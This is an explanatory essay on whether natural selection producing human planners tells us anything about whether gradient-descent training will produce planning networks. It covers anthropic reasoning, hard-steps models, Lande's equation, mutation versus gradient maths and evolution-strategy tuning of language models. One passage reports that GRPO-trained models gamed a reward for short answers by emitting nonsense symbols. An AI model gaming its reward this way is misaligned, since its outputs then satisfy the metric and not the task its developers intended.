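Natural selection has produced at least one species that plans: humans. People draw three different conclusions from this: that selection can produce planners, that it often does, and that it will wherever certain conditions hold, such as the patchy landscapes in Mugan and MacIver's simulations. The human case establishes only the first. To show that selection often produces planners, we would need to know the share of cases in which it does, but we have one success and no count of the failures. To show that it will under certain conditions, we would need to compare places that meet those conditions with places that don't.

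The one success is also a biased sample, because only a species that can reason about its origins asks how often selection produces planners. Any such species will find planners in its own ancestry, however rare planners are, just as every member of a club for lottery winners has won, whatever the odds were. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

### Easy and hard intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, apply this point to an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that human engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence before long, since blind evolution did. The argument depends on the premise that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether our existence supports that premise.

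They contrast two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, no such path exists, and only one planet with life in $10^{1000}$ reaches human-level intelligence, by extraordinary luck. In both scenarios, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

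The difference would matter to anyone hoping to copy evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the neurons of a billion years of animal life within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. Engineers could probably skip much of that work. But if intelligence is hard to evolve, simulating one Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it, and engineers would need to simulate a vast number of planets.

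### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Whether our existence favours the easy scenario depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in some group, your "reference class". The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

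Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you later learn that your room is among the first ten.

| | Before you know your room | After you learn it is one of rooms 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
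| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

On SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't favour either scenario, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. On SIA, our existence favours the easy scenario, which contains about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us, and multiplies its odds against the hard scenario by that factor. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that it is false.

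That is a strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to it. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives the slightest credence to the world having infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. SIA also leaves room for intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so it doesn't show that intelligence is common in the everyday sense.

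The physicist Daniel Whitmire argues, without appealing to SIA, that our existence is informative. If a coin has landed heads $N$ times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by the chance a fair coin had of doing that before the tosses, $(1/2)^N$, even though we now know the result. He thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way. The analogy is doubtful because someone would have seen the coin land tails, but nobody observes a planet where no observers evolve.

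Even if Whitmire is right, one case tells us little about frequency. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept his argument and calculate what follows. If a theory predicts an average of $n$ technological civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-n}$$

This chance falls below 5% when $n$ is less than 0.051, so they reject theories that predict fewer civilizations than that. With their figure of $2 \times 10^{22}$ stars, a theory that predicts one civilization for every $4 \times 10^{23}$ stars survives their test.

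### Abilities that arose more than once

Animals outside our own ancestry offer better evidence. The selection effect guarantees planners among our ancestors, but not among the ancestors of ravens. When separate lineages evolve the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, the cases outside our lineage are much closer to a fair sample.

Suppose a thousand other lineages had nervous systems from which planning could have evolved. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving it, we would expect 0.001 planners among them, and finding even one would be very surprising. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, we would expect about ten.

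The animals that may plan are only distantly related. *Time in mind*, a review of research on animals' sense of time, dates the split between the crow family's lineage and ours to about 320 million years ago and counts flexible planning among the abilities that crows and great apes evolved separately. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet in trials described in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, octopuses that could not see the food still chose the correct exit from an opaque corridor about three times in four. *Portia* and related jumping spiders also choose detours in advance.

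We can't be certain that any of these animals plans. As with the ravens' saved tokens, learned values or a remembered location might explain what they do. The results also differ between close relatives. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays stored food where they expected to go hungry but Canada jays did not, and that squirrel monkeys passed a test of planning for a future need that rhesus macaques failed. It adds that some findings have failed to replicate. If the tests do measure planning, a fairly large brain is not enough to produce it.

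### How independent are the cases?

Birds and mammals are the best evidence for separate origins. Both have an enlarged pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes how it grew independently in each group from the smaller, simpler pallium of a reptile-like ancestor. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* notes that the pallial circuits in birds resemble those of the mammalian cortex but use classes of neurons that the cortex lacks.

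Other evidence points to a shared inheritance. An animal that follows a route to a goal it can no longer see needs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that this ability goes back to a common ancestor. If so, the spider's detour and the human's rely partly on the same inherited ability. In *Cephalopod Brains*, Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018) consider it an open question how far octopus brains have equivalents of vertebrate structures.

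Every candidate also has neurons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems, which they take to have evolved only once, could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The common ancestor might also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the ancestor of all animals with eyes already had. Lineages that shared an environment could also have benefited from the same lucky event. If the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs made room for brainier animals, it helped ravens, elephants and humans alike.

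Convergence is therefore evidence mainly about evolution after nervous systems appeared. It suggests that, from then on, selection did not need astronomical luck to produce flexible animals that may be able to plan.

### The lineages that don't plan

A list of clever animals leaves out the far larger number of organisms that do well without planning. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × $10^{30}$ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) and $10^{19}$ insects, against fewer than $10^{10}$ humans, which is more than a billion insects for each person. Inborn rules can guide even a long migration. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports planning in a great ape but predicts the ability in only a subset of animals.

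Counting individual organisms can't give us the base rate, because a billion insects of one species are not a billion separate attempts to evolve planning. The rate also depends on whether we measure it per lineage or per planet. If a planet has a million lineages, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of evolving a planner, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Planners would then be common among planets with life, even though very few lineages evolved them. We would still need to know whether a single trained network is more like a lineage or a planet.

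### From some planning to human-level intelligence

Evidence about ravens and octopuses doesn't carry over to human-level intelligence, which we know of in only one species. In his slides, Shulman lists three readings of the animal evidence under SSA. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. It may instead be a hard step up from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the common ancestor of these animals may have had an unusually extensible brain, which observers find in their past because they wouldn't exist without it.

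An ability can also be useful without leading to a more general one. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals with chess programs, which beat people at chess but don't easily adapt to other tasks. However, the lack of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it looks that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have driven many species extinct and occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need, so the first such species on a planet may usually prevent a second.

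### Carter's argument from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our late arrival on Earth suggests we are rare. He compared the Earth's habitable lifetime with the average time intelligent observers would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable forever. If that average were much shorter, we should probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If the two times were about equal, it would be a coincidence, since Carter saw no link between the pace of biology and the life of a star. The remaining possibility is that observers usually take far longer to evolve than a planet allows. Most planets then never produce any, and the few that do tend to produce them late, as ours did.

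In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", each essential and each unlikely to happen within the planet's habitable lifetime. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares them to five locks that someone has an hour to pick by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but we hear only about people who open all five within the hour. In one such success, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so the three hardest locks took similar times. In a successful attempt, a lock that takes a million years on average would typically take about as long as those three. Timing can therefore give some evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

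Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step $m$ out of $n$ on a planet that completes them all within its habitable lifetime $t_h$:

$$\langle t_m \rangle = \frac{m\,t_h}{n+1}$$

If humans are the last step and arrived 80% of the way through the habitable lifetime, then $n/(n+1) = 0.8$, and $n = 4$. Carter had assumed a habitable lifetime of 10 billion years, which put us near the middle and suggested only one or two steps. Watson also allows for periods when the next step couldn't yet happen, for example because oxygen was still building up. With 1.5 billion years of such delays and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, his best fit is between two and three steps, including the human one.

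Intelligence could be rare even if it required few hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) explains that a longer future for life on Earth would imply fewer hard steps, but that a single step can be arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom draw the more limited conclusion from the model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They add that the timing of our evolution can't show whether evolution usually reaches a dead end early. If a nervous system that can't be extended soon evolves on most planets and crowds out better ones, intelligence will be rare, but it won't arrive any later on the planets where it does arise.

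### The 2025 reassessment

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People regard these as improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without a trace, or the first lineage to succeed may have taken the available niche or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat it.

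Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for our late arrival that doesn't depend on luck. People need at least about 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen to live long-term, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. If the environment had to change first, intelligence could be likely and still come late. They claim only to have produced a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have falsified it.

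Oxygen doesn't explain why human-level intelligence then took another 400 million years. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the human combination of traits as an unlikely step. Mills and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that most of those traits exist in other animals to some degree, and that modern humans may have displaced other hominins that were evolving in a similar direction.

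Astronomers may be able to test part of the dispute. Watson predicts that they almost certainly won't find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life, while Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Either result would mostly be evidence about steps that came before the first nervous system, as four of the five candidate steps did. Those early steps could make planets with planners rare even if selection readily turns nervous systems into planners.

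## How closely does gradient descent resemble natural selection mathematically?

The history of life is evidence about how easily training produces networks that plan only if gradient descent works enough like natural selection. The individual steps of the two processes can be very similar. When mutations are small, some simple kinds of selection provably follow the gradient on average. But the proofs rest on assumptions that real organisms often violate, and they concern only the direction of the next step, so they establish much less about the final design.

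### Lande's equation

The gradient descent update, with weights $w$, step size $\eta$ and loss $L$, is

$$\Delta w = -\eta \nabla L(w)$$

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published an equation of almost the same form for the traits of a population:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\bar{z}$ lists the population's mean traits, such as leg length and wing length, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in those means over one generation. The selection gradient $\beta$ lists how much relative fitness (an individual's reproductive success divided by the average) rises with one extra unit of each trait while the other traits stay the same. The diagonal entries of the genetic covariance matrix $G$ measure each trait's heritable variation, and the other entries measure how much the traits vary together because of shared inheritance.

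Both equations multiply a slope by a term that sets the size of the response. Gradient descent has a minus sign only because training lowers a loss, while selection raises fitness. The main difference is that gradient descent multiplies the slope by a single number, $\eta$, while Lande's equation uses a matrix.

Suppose that in some insect each extra millimetre of leg raises relative fitness by 0.1, and each extra millimetre of wing lowers it by 0.05. Suppose also that insects that inherit long legs tend to inherit long wings. With plausible numbers for the variation,

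$$\Delta\bar{z} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -0.05 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Legs get 0.25 millimetres longer, and wings get 0.1 millimetres longer even though selection favours shorter ones. Gradient descent on the same slopes would shorten the wings. The population's mean fitness still rises by about 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%, but the population doesn't take the steepest path uphill. If it has no heritable variation in some direction, no amount of selection can move it that way. The two equations match exactly, apart from the sign, only when every trait varies equally and independently.

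Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, a post on a mathematics blog, derives Lande's equation from a more general one that George Price published in 1970. With $F$ for fitness and bars for population averages,

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, z)}{\bar{F}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(F\,\Delta z)}{\bar{F}}$$

The first term is the effect of selection, which is large when fitter individuals have more of the trait. The second covers any systematic difference between parents and their offspring. Price's equation assumes nothing about genes and follows from the definition of an average. Lande's equation comes from applying Price's to the inherited part of each trait, setting the second term to zero and approximating fitness by a straight line. It is therefore an approximation unless the traits follow a bell curve and selection takes a fairly simple form. It also covers one generation at a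 time, and $G$ itself can evolve.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from Price's equation too and arrives at a formula that covers selection and most training methods:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The parameters $\theta$ can be mean traits or weights. The force $f$ is usually the slope of performance, the matrix $M$ rescales the movement, the bias $b$ includes terms such as momentum (continuing partly in the direction of earlier steps), and $\xi$ is noise. $M$ is the covariance matrix in natural selection, just a step size in plain gradient descent, and a matrix calculated from the curvature of the loss in Newton's method, a classic way to find a minimum. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, has momentum and a separate scale for each weight, so it is a little closer to Lande's equation than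 plain gradient descent is.

Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and at the end of his derivation he describes it as a way of dividing change into parts. This makes it useful for comparing methods by what each uses for $M$. But a formula with terms for a force, a matrix, a bias and noise will fit a great many processes, so the fact that two methods share this form is weak evidence that they produce the same results.

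### What a random mutation achieves

A stronger result would derive the gradient from blind mutation. Suppose a network has a million weights, and a mutation adds a random number to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mutated network replaces the old one only if its loss is lower. Suppose also that the loss is linear near the starting point.

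Only the part of the mutation that points straight downhill affects the loss. Call it $s$. It follows the same bell curve as each single weight's change, so it is positive half the time, and then the mutation survives. Counting a rejected mutation as a step of zero, the average movement downhill is

$$\int_0^\infty s\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\,e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}\,ds = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sigma$$

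Sideways movements are equally likely in opposite directions, so they average to zero and the mean step points exactly down the gradient. Its length is the same on a gentle slope as on a steep one, because the rule depends only on whether the loss fell, not on how far.

An individual mutation differs greatly from this average. Its length is about $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of weights, or 1,000$\sigma$. A successful mutation moves about 0.8$\sigma$ downhill on average, so it travels more than a thousand times as far sideways as downhill, at an angle of about 89.95 degrees to the steepest downhill direction.

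Sideways movement is harmless on a constant slope, but it can raise the loss if the slope is curved. If the slope is $g$ and the loss curves upwards equally in all directions, the curvature adds $\tfrac{1}{2}c\ell^2$ to the loss for a move of length $\ell$. A mutation of length 1,000$\sigma$ then adds 500,000$c\sigma^2$, while its typical gain from the slope is only about $g\sigma$. Most mutations will therefore fail once $\sigma$ is larger than roughly $0.000002\,g/c$. Gradient descent makes no sideways movement, so its step can be as long as $2g/c$, a million times that limit on $\sigma$, before it raises the loss. The difference is much smaller if the loss is flat in most directions.

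The gap exists because each trial provides more information in gradient descent than in mutation and selection. Accepting or rejecting a mutation gives a single yes or no for a million simultaneous changes. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient, works backwards through the network's arithmetic and gives a separate derivative for every weight, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

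### The proof for small mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove the mutation result for networks of any architecture, provided that the loss depends only on the weights and the mutations are vanishingly small. Their set-up has a single network that mutates repeatedly. Selection in this case doesn't need a pool of competitors, which partly answers the objection that gradient descent can't resemble selection because it lacks one.

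They also analyze a less strict rule, which always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss and keeps one that raises it by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-\kappa\Delta L}$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the rule stricter. Under this rule, the average movement is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $\kappa\sigma^2/2$, so a steeper slope does produce a longer step. This version is probably the better model of biology, because a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck.

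The forgiving rule is also noisier. With the strict rule, a single lineage follows the path of gradient descent more closely as its mutations get smaller. The forgiving rule's noise shrinks only as fast as the learning rate, so a single lineage keeps straying from that path however small its mutations are, and only the average over many lineages follows the gradient.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict rule on a network with 90 parameters that learned a sine curve. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. When they repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same value for each weight as gradient descent did. With the forgiving rule, single runs looked little like gradient descent, though their average still roughly matched it. Natural selection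 has run once on Earth, so the behaviour of an average lineage is only a rough guide to any actual one.

Their proof also covers mutations of unequal size. A weight whose mutations are ten times as large as another's moves 100 times as far in response to the same slope. This corresponds to the simplest form of Lande's matrix, which has different amounts of variation on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

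### From one network to a lineage

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar result for a population. His model organisms have a genome made of continuous numbers, and they reproduce without sex. Every offspring's genome differs from its parent's by a small bell-curve mutation of size $\mu$. If the genomes form a narrow, round cloud with mean $\phi_g$ and variance $s_g^2$ in generation $g$, then

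$$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + s_g^2\,\nabla\log F(\phi_g), \qquad s_{g+1}^2 = s_g^2 + \mu^2$$

A population moves up the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, and its variance acts as the learning rate. A population of identical individuals has no variance, so at first it can't respond to selection. If mutation adds $\mu^2$ of variance each generation, the variance after 100 generations is $100\mu^2$, and the population responds 100 times as strongly as it did after one.

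The cloud eventually becomes too wide for the approximation, which needs the logarithm of fitness to have a simple curved shape across the whole cloud. Grimmer therefore repeatedly switches to following a smaller, randomly chosen subpopulation. The switching adds noise, so he describes the result as noisy gradient ascent. Many such lineages, weighted by their fitness, together recover the behaviour of the whole population. His proof allows the fitness function to change between generations, as it does when each generation of birds meets different predators. The population then follows a changing gradient, much as some training methods calculate each step from a fresh batch of examples.

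The smallest model that still involves reproduction has one parent and two mutated offspring, one of which survives to be the next parent. If the fitter offspring is likelier to survive, the lineage moves up the gradient on average, under the following conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
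- Mutations are extremely small.
- Offspring inherit from a single parent.

A larger population behaves the same way if every new mutation either spreads to all its members or dies out before the next one arises.

### When the conditions fail

DNA is written in four letters, and a mutation cannot go halfway from one letter to another. Comparing the fitness of two neighbouring genomes therefore gives a difference rather than a slope. Real mutations are also more likely in some directions than in others. As a result, the average step is at best a rough and biased estimate of the gradient.

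Large mutations can also cross barriers that stop gradient descent. Imagine a loss that equals 1 at $w = 0$, rises to a hump at $w = 1$ and falls to 0 at $w = 2$, staying below 1 between 1.5 and 2.5. The slope at $w = 0$ is zero, so gradient descent stays there. Mutations with $\sigma = 1$ land in the better valley about 6% of the time, whereas mutations with $\sigma = 0.1$ practically never do. Whitelam and colleagues distinguish small mutations, which approximate gradient descent, from larger ones, which can still learn but follow different dynamics. If the mutations are larger still, learning is too slow to be useful.

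Recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in sexual reproduction, breaks up sets of genes that work well only together. As Fruit of Preterition explains, variation due to such sets affects which parents succeed but adds nothing to the next generation's response to selection, so $G$ includes only effects that add up gene by gene. But recombination also lets many small mutations spread at the same time, each according to its own effect on fitness. If the population mixes completely and fitness is fixed, the result about gradients holds again even with several mutations spreading at once.

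Of the conditions for a close mathematical resemblance, fixed fitness is the hardest to do without. Where males are scarce, parents who have sons tend to get more grandchildren, so sons become more common until the advantage disappears. Fitness here depends on what the rest of the population is doing, so its slope changes as the population responds. In a population with three types, each of which beats one rival and loses to the other, every generation can take a step uphill and the population can still end up where it started. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, can cycle in the same way. Gradient descent on a fixed set of examples can't, because steps that keep lowering a fixed loss can't lead back to the starting point, where the loss was higher.

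### Two modules that must match

Gradient descent and natural selection can behave very differently even when fitness is fixed. Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a mechanism that compares their outputs. The network passes the value on if the outputs agree, and otherwise its output is useless. A random mutation almost never makes the same change to both modules, so nearly every mutation to either one ruins the network. Gradient descent can still train the modules because it changes both together.

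In the smallest version, each module is a single weight. Call the two weights $a$ and $b$, and let the loss near the starting point be

$$L = -\frac{a+b}{2} + 10{,}000\,(a-b)^2$$

The first part of the loss falls as the average of the two weights rises, and the second adds a large penalty for any mismatch. At $a = b$ the penalty is at its minimum, so its slope is zero and only the first part contributes to the gradient, which is −½ for each weight. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent raises each weight by 0.01, the loss falls by 0.01, and the modules still match.

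When mutations have $\sigma = 0.01$, the two weights typically end up about 0.014 apart. This mismatch adds about 2 to the loss, while a better average lowers it by less than 0.01. Only about 2% of mutations lower the loss overall. If each module had 1,000 weights and every one had to match its counterpart, a mutation of this size would essentially never lower the loss.

This is consistent with the proof for small mutations. With $\sigma$ at one millionth, the penalty is far smaller than the typical gain, and selection accepts nearly half of all mutations to the two single weights. But each step is then 10,000 times smaller, so mutations small enough for the proof to apply can be so small that a lineage would need an enormous number of generations to improve much.

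Organisms have matching parts, such as left and right legs, largely because the same genes help to build both, so one mutation can lengthen both legs. Whether a change is small depends on how the design is encoded. Shared genes make it easy to change both legs together, which would be almost impossible if each leg had its own set of genes.

### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of method on the same network. Evolution strategies are training methods that work with a population of randomly altered copies. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes them as approximating a gradient by random changes to the weights. In each round, the program makes $N$ copies of the current network, adds noise $\epsilon_n$ to copy $n$ and measures its reward. It then updates the network by

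$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $Z_n$ is how far the copy's reward lies above or below the round's average, in standard deviations. No copy survives. The update moves towards the changes that did well and away from those that did badly, so it gets some information even from failures, and it is already closer to gradient descent than keeping only the winner would be.

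Earlier versions used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported success with a population of 30 on language models (networks that generate text) with up to 8 billion weights. The paper compared this method with two forms of reinforcement learning, including the widely used GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then uses backpropagation to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely. It therefore also learns from random trials, but it varies the answers rather than the weights.

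The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, and GRPO raised it by about 21. In a second test, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense symbols that were short enough to score well. A penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies did not produce such nonsense even without a penalty.

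Later comparisons were less favourable to the evolution strategy. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same strategy on two smaller models and found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the two methods about equal on a newer model, with the evolution strategy slightly ahead on most tasks.

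| Countdown accuracy | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 75.1% after 100 rounds, 78.6% after 300 | 74.5% |

The first two rows are for the same model, but GRPO's scores differ by more than 40 points. Abdi and colleagues suggest that this could be due to differences in GRPO's implementation, the settings or the evaluation method. Much of the early advantage of evolution strategies may therefore have come from comparison with a weak GRPO baseline. The results still show that a population of 30 can tune billions of weights and usually come close to the accuracy of a gradient-based method.

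### Similar scores, different weights

The tuned networks differ much more than their scores do. Hoy and colleagues trained one copy of the model with each method on four tasks in a row. After every task, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. The two methods also moved the weights in directions almost at right angles to each other.

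Sideways movement explains most of this. By their calculation, at most about eight billionths of the squared length of a step lies along the gradient when the model has 4 billion weights and the population is 30. The rest is a random walk, whose expected length after $T$ rounds with $d$ weights is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{Td}{N}} = 0.00075 \times \sqrt{\frac{100 \times 4{,}000{,}000{,}000}{30}} \approx 87$$

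The measured distance was 87.28 after the first 100 rounds. After 400 rounds it was 173.00, and the formula gives 173. A theory that leaves out the task therefore predicts almost perfectly how far the network moves, even though the task accounts for all of the improvement in the network's score.

The random walk does so little damage because the loss for the task in training is flat in nearly all directions. This also helps explain how 30 copies can be enough, since sideways movement hardly raises the loss, whereas on an evenly curved loss it would raise it enough to severely weaken selection. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two finished networks in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy between them, so the two solutions lie in one broad valley of the loss.

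A direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for another. Abdi and colleagues tuned a model on Countdown and kept testing its common-sense reasoning. With the evolution strategy, common-sense accuracy ended about 10% below its best level and was still falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. With GRPO, common-sense accuracy stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues got a more mixed result over four tasks. The evolution strategy lowered a general knowledge score from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

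These experiments compare two ways of tuning a network that gradient descent had already trained extensively, so they can't show what an evolution strategy would produce from random weights. The distances between the tuned networks' weights also don't show whether the networks use different internal methods to solve problems, such as search in one and heuristics in the other.

### Why similar steps can lead to different designs

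Two processes that steadily reduce the same loss can still finish with different designs. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero loss. The loss always has the same slope with respect to each weight, so plain gradient descent moves both weights equally. By Lande's equation, if a population has nine times as much heritable variation in the second weight as in the first, selection moves the second weight nine times as far.

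| Process | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for the training example | Output for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Selection with unequal variation | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent | 2 and −2 | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 |

All three networks fit the training example exactly but give different outputs for an input that wasn't in training. The training of the first two differs only in the matrix that multiplies the slope, and that of the first and third only in the starting weights. All three solutions have the same training loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one training reaches.

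Natural selection and the training of a language model differ in all these respects and in their objectives. Selection alters genes that guide the growth of a brain, and it began with simple cells whose success depended partly on their rivals. Training usually alters the weights directly, from a random start, to lower a loss that an engineer specified. So a proof that both follow a gradient locally doesn't let us infer from human evolution that training will produce a planner. Gradient descent can produce one only if the network's weights can reach it along a path that lowers the loss, and Lande's equation doesn't establish whether such a path exists.

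## Where does the comparison with training break?

Training differs from natural selection in what it alters and what it rewards. It also differs in that natural selection worked in many separate lineages at once, and brains keep learning for years after genes have guided their growth. Writers on AI safety have mostly debated these differences to decide whether AI systems will have the goals their developers want. Some of the differences also affect whether training is likely to produce a planner, with some making it more likely and others less.

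### The genomic bottleneck

Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network separately, but natural selection can change a brain's connections only by changing the genes that guide its growth. This difference matters little for a very small brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to specify each one. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates that the human genome can't specify every connection in a human brain.

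The human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, so it takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits to name the neuron that a connection leads to. With $10^{14}$ connections, a full list needs

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Even if every letter described brain wiring, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small to specify all of it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and puts the shortfall at a millionfold or more, slightly above what his own figures give.

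The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador thinks such rules, rather than clever learning, explain most animal behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Often the rules provide a basic structure and experience fills in the details. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

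Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The program trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Shuvaev and colleagues then tested the rebuilt network before it had any further training. Guessing would score 10% on either of these tasks:

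| Task | Compression | Score when rebuilt | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognizing ten kinds of object in photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500-fold. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. After a mild 4.9-fold compression, they ran normally and adapted faster when gravity rose by half. The compression seems to have removed odd solutions that worked only in the original setting.

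These experiments show that short rules can encode a lot of innate skill, but not that natural selection would find those rules. Gradient descent fitted both networks, and each cycle copied learned weights back into the "genome", which real inheritance doesn't do.

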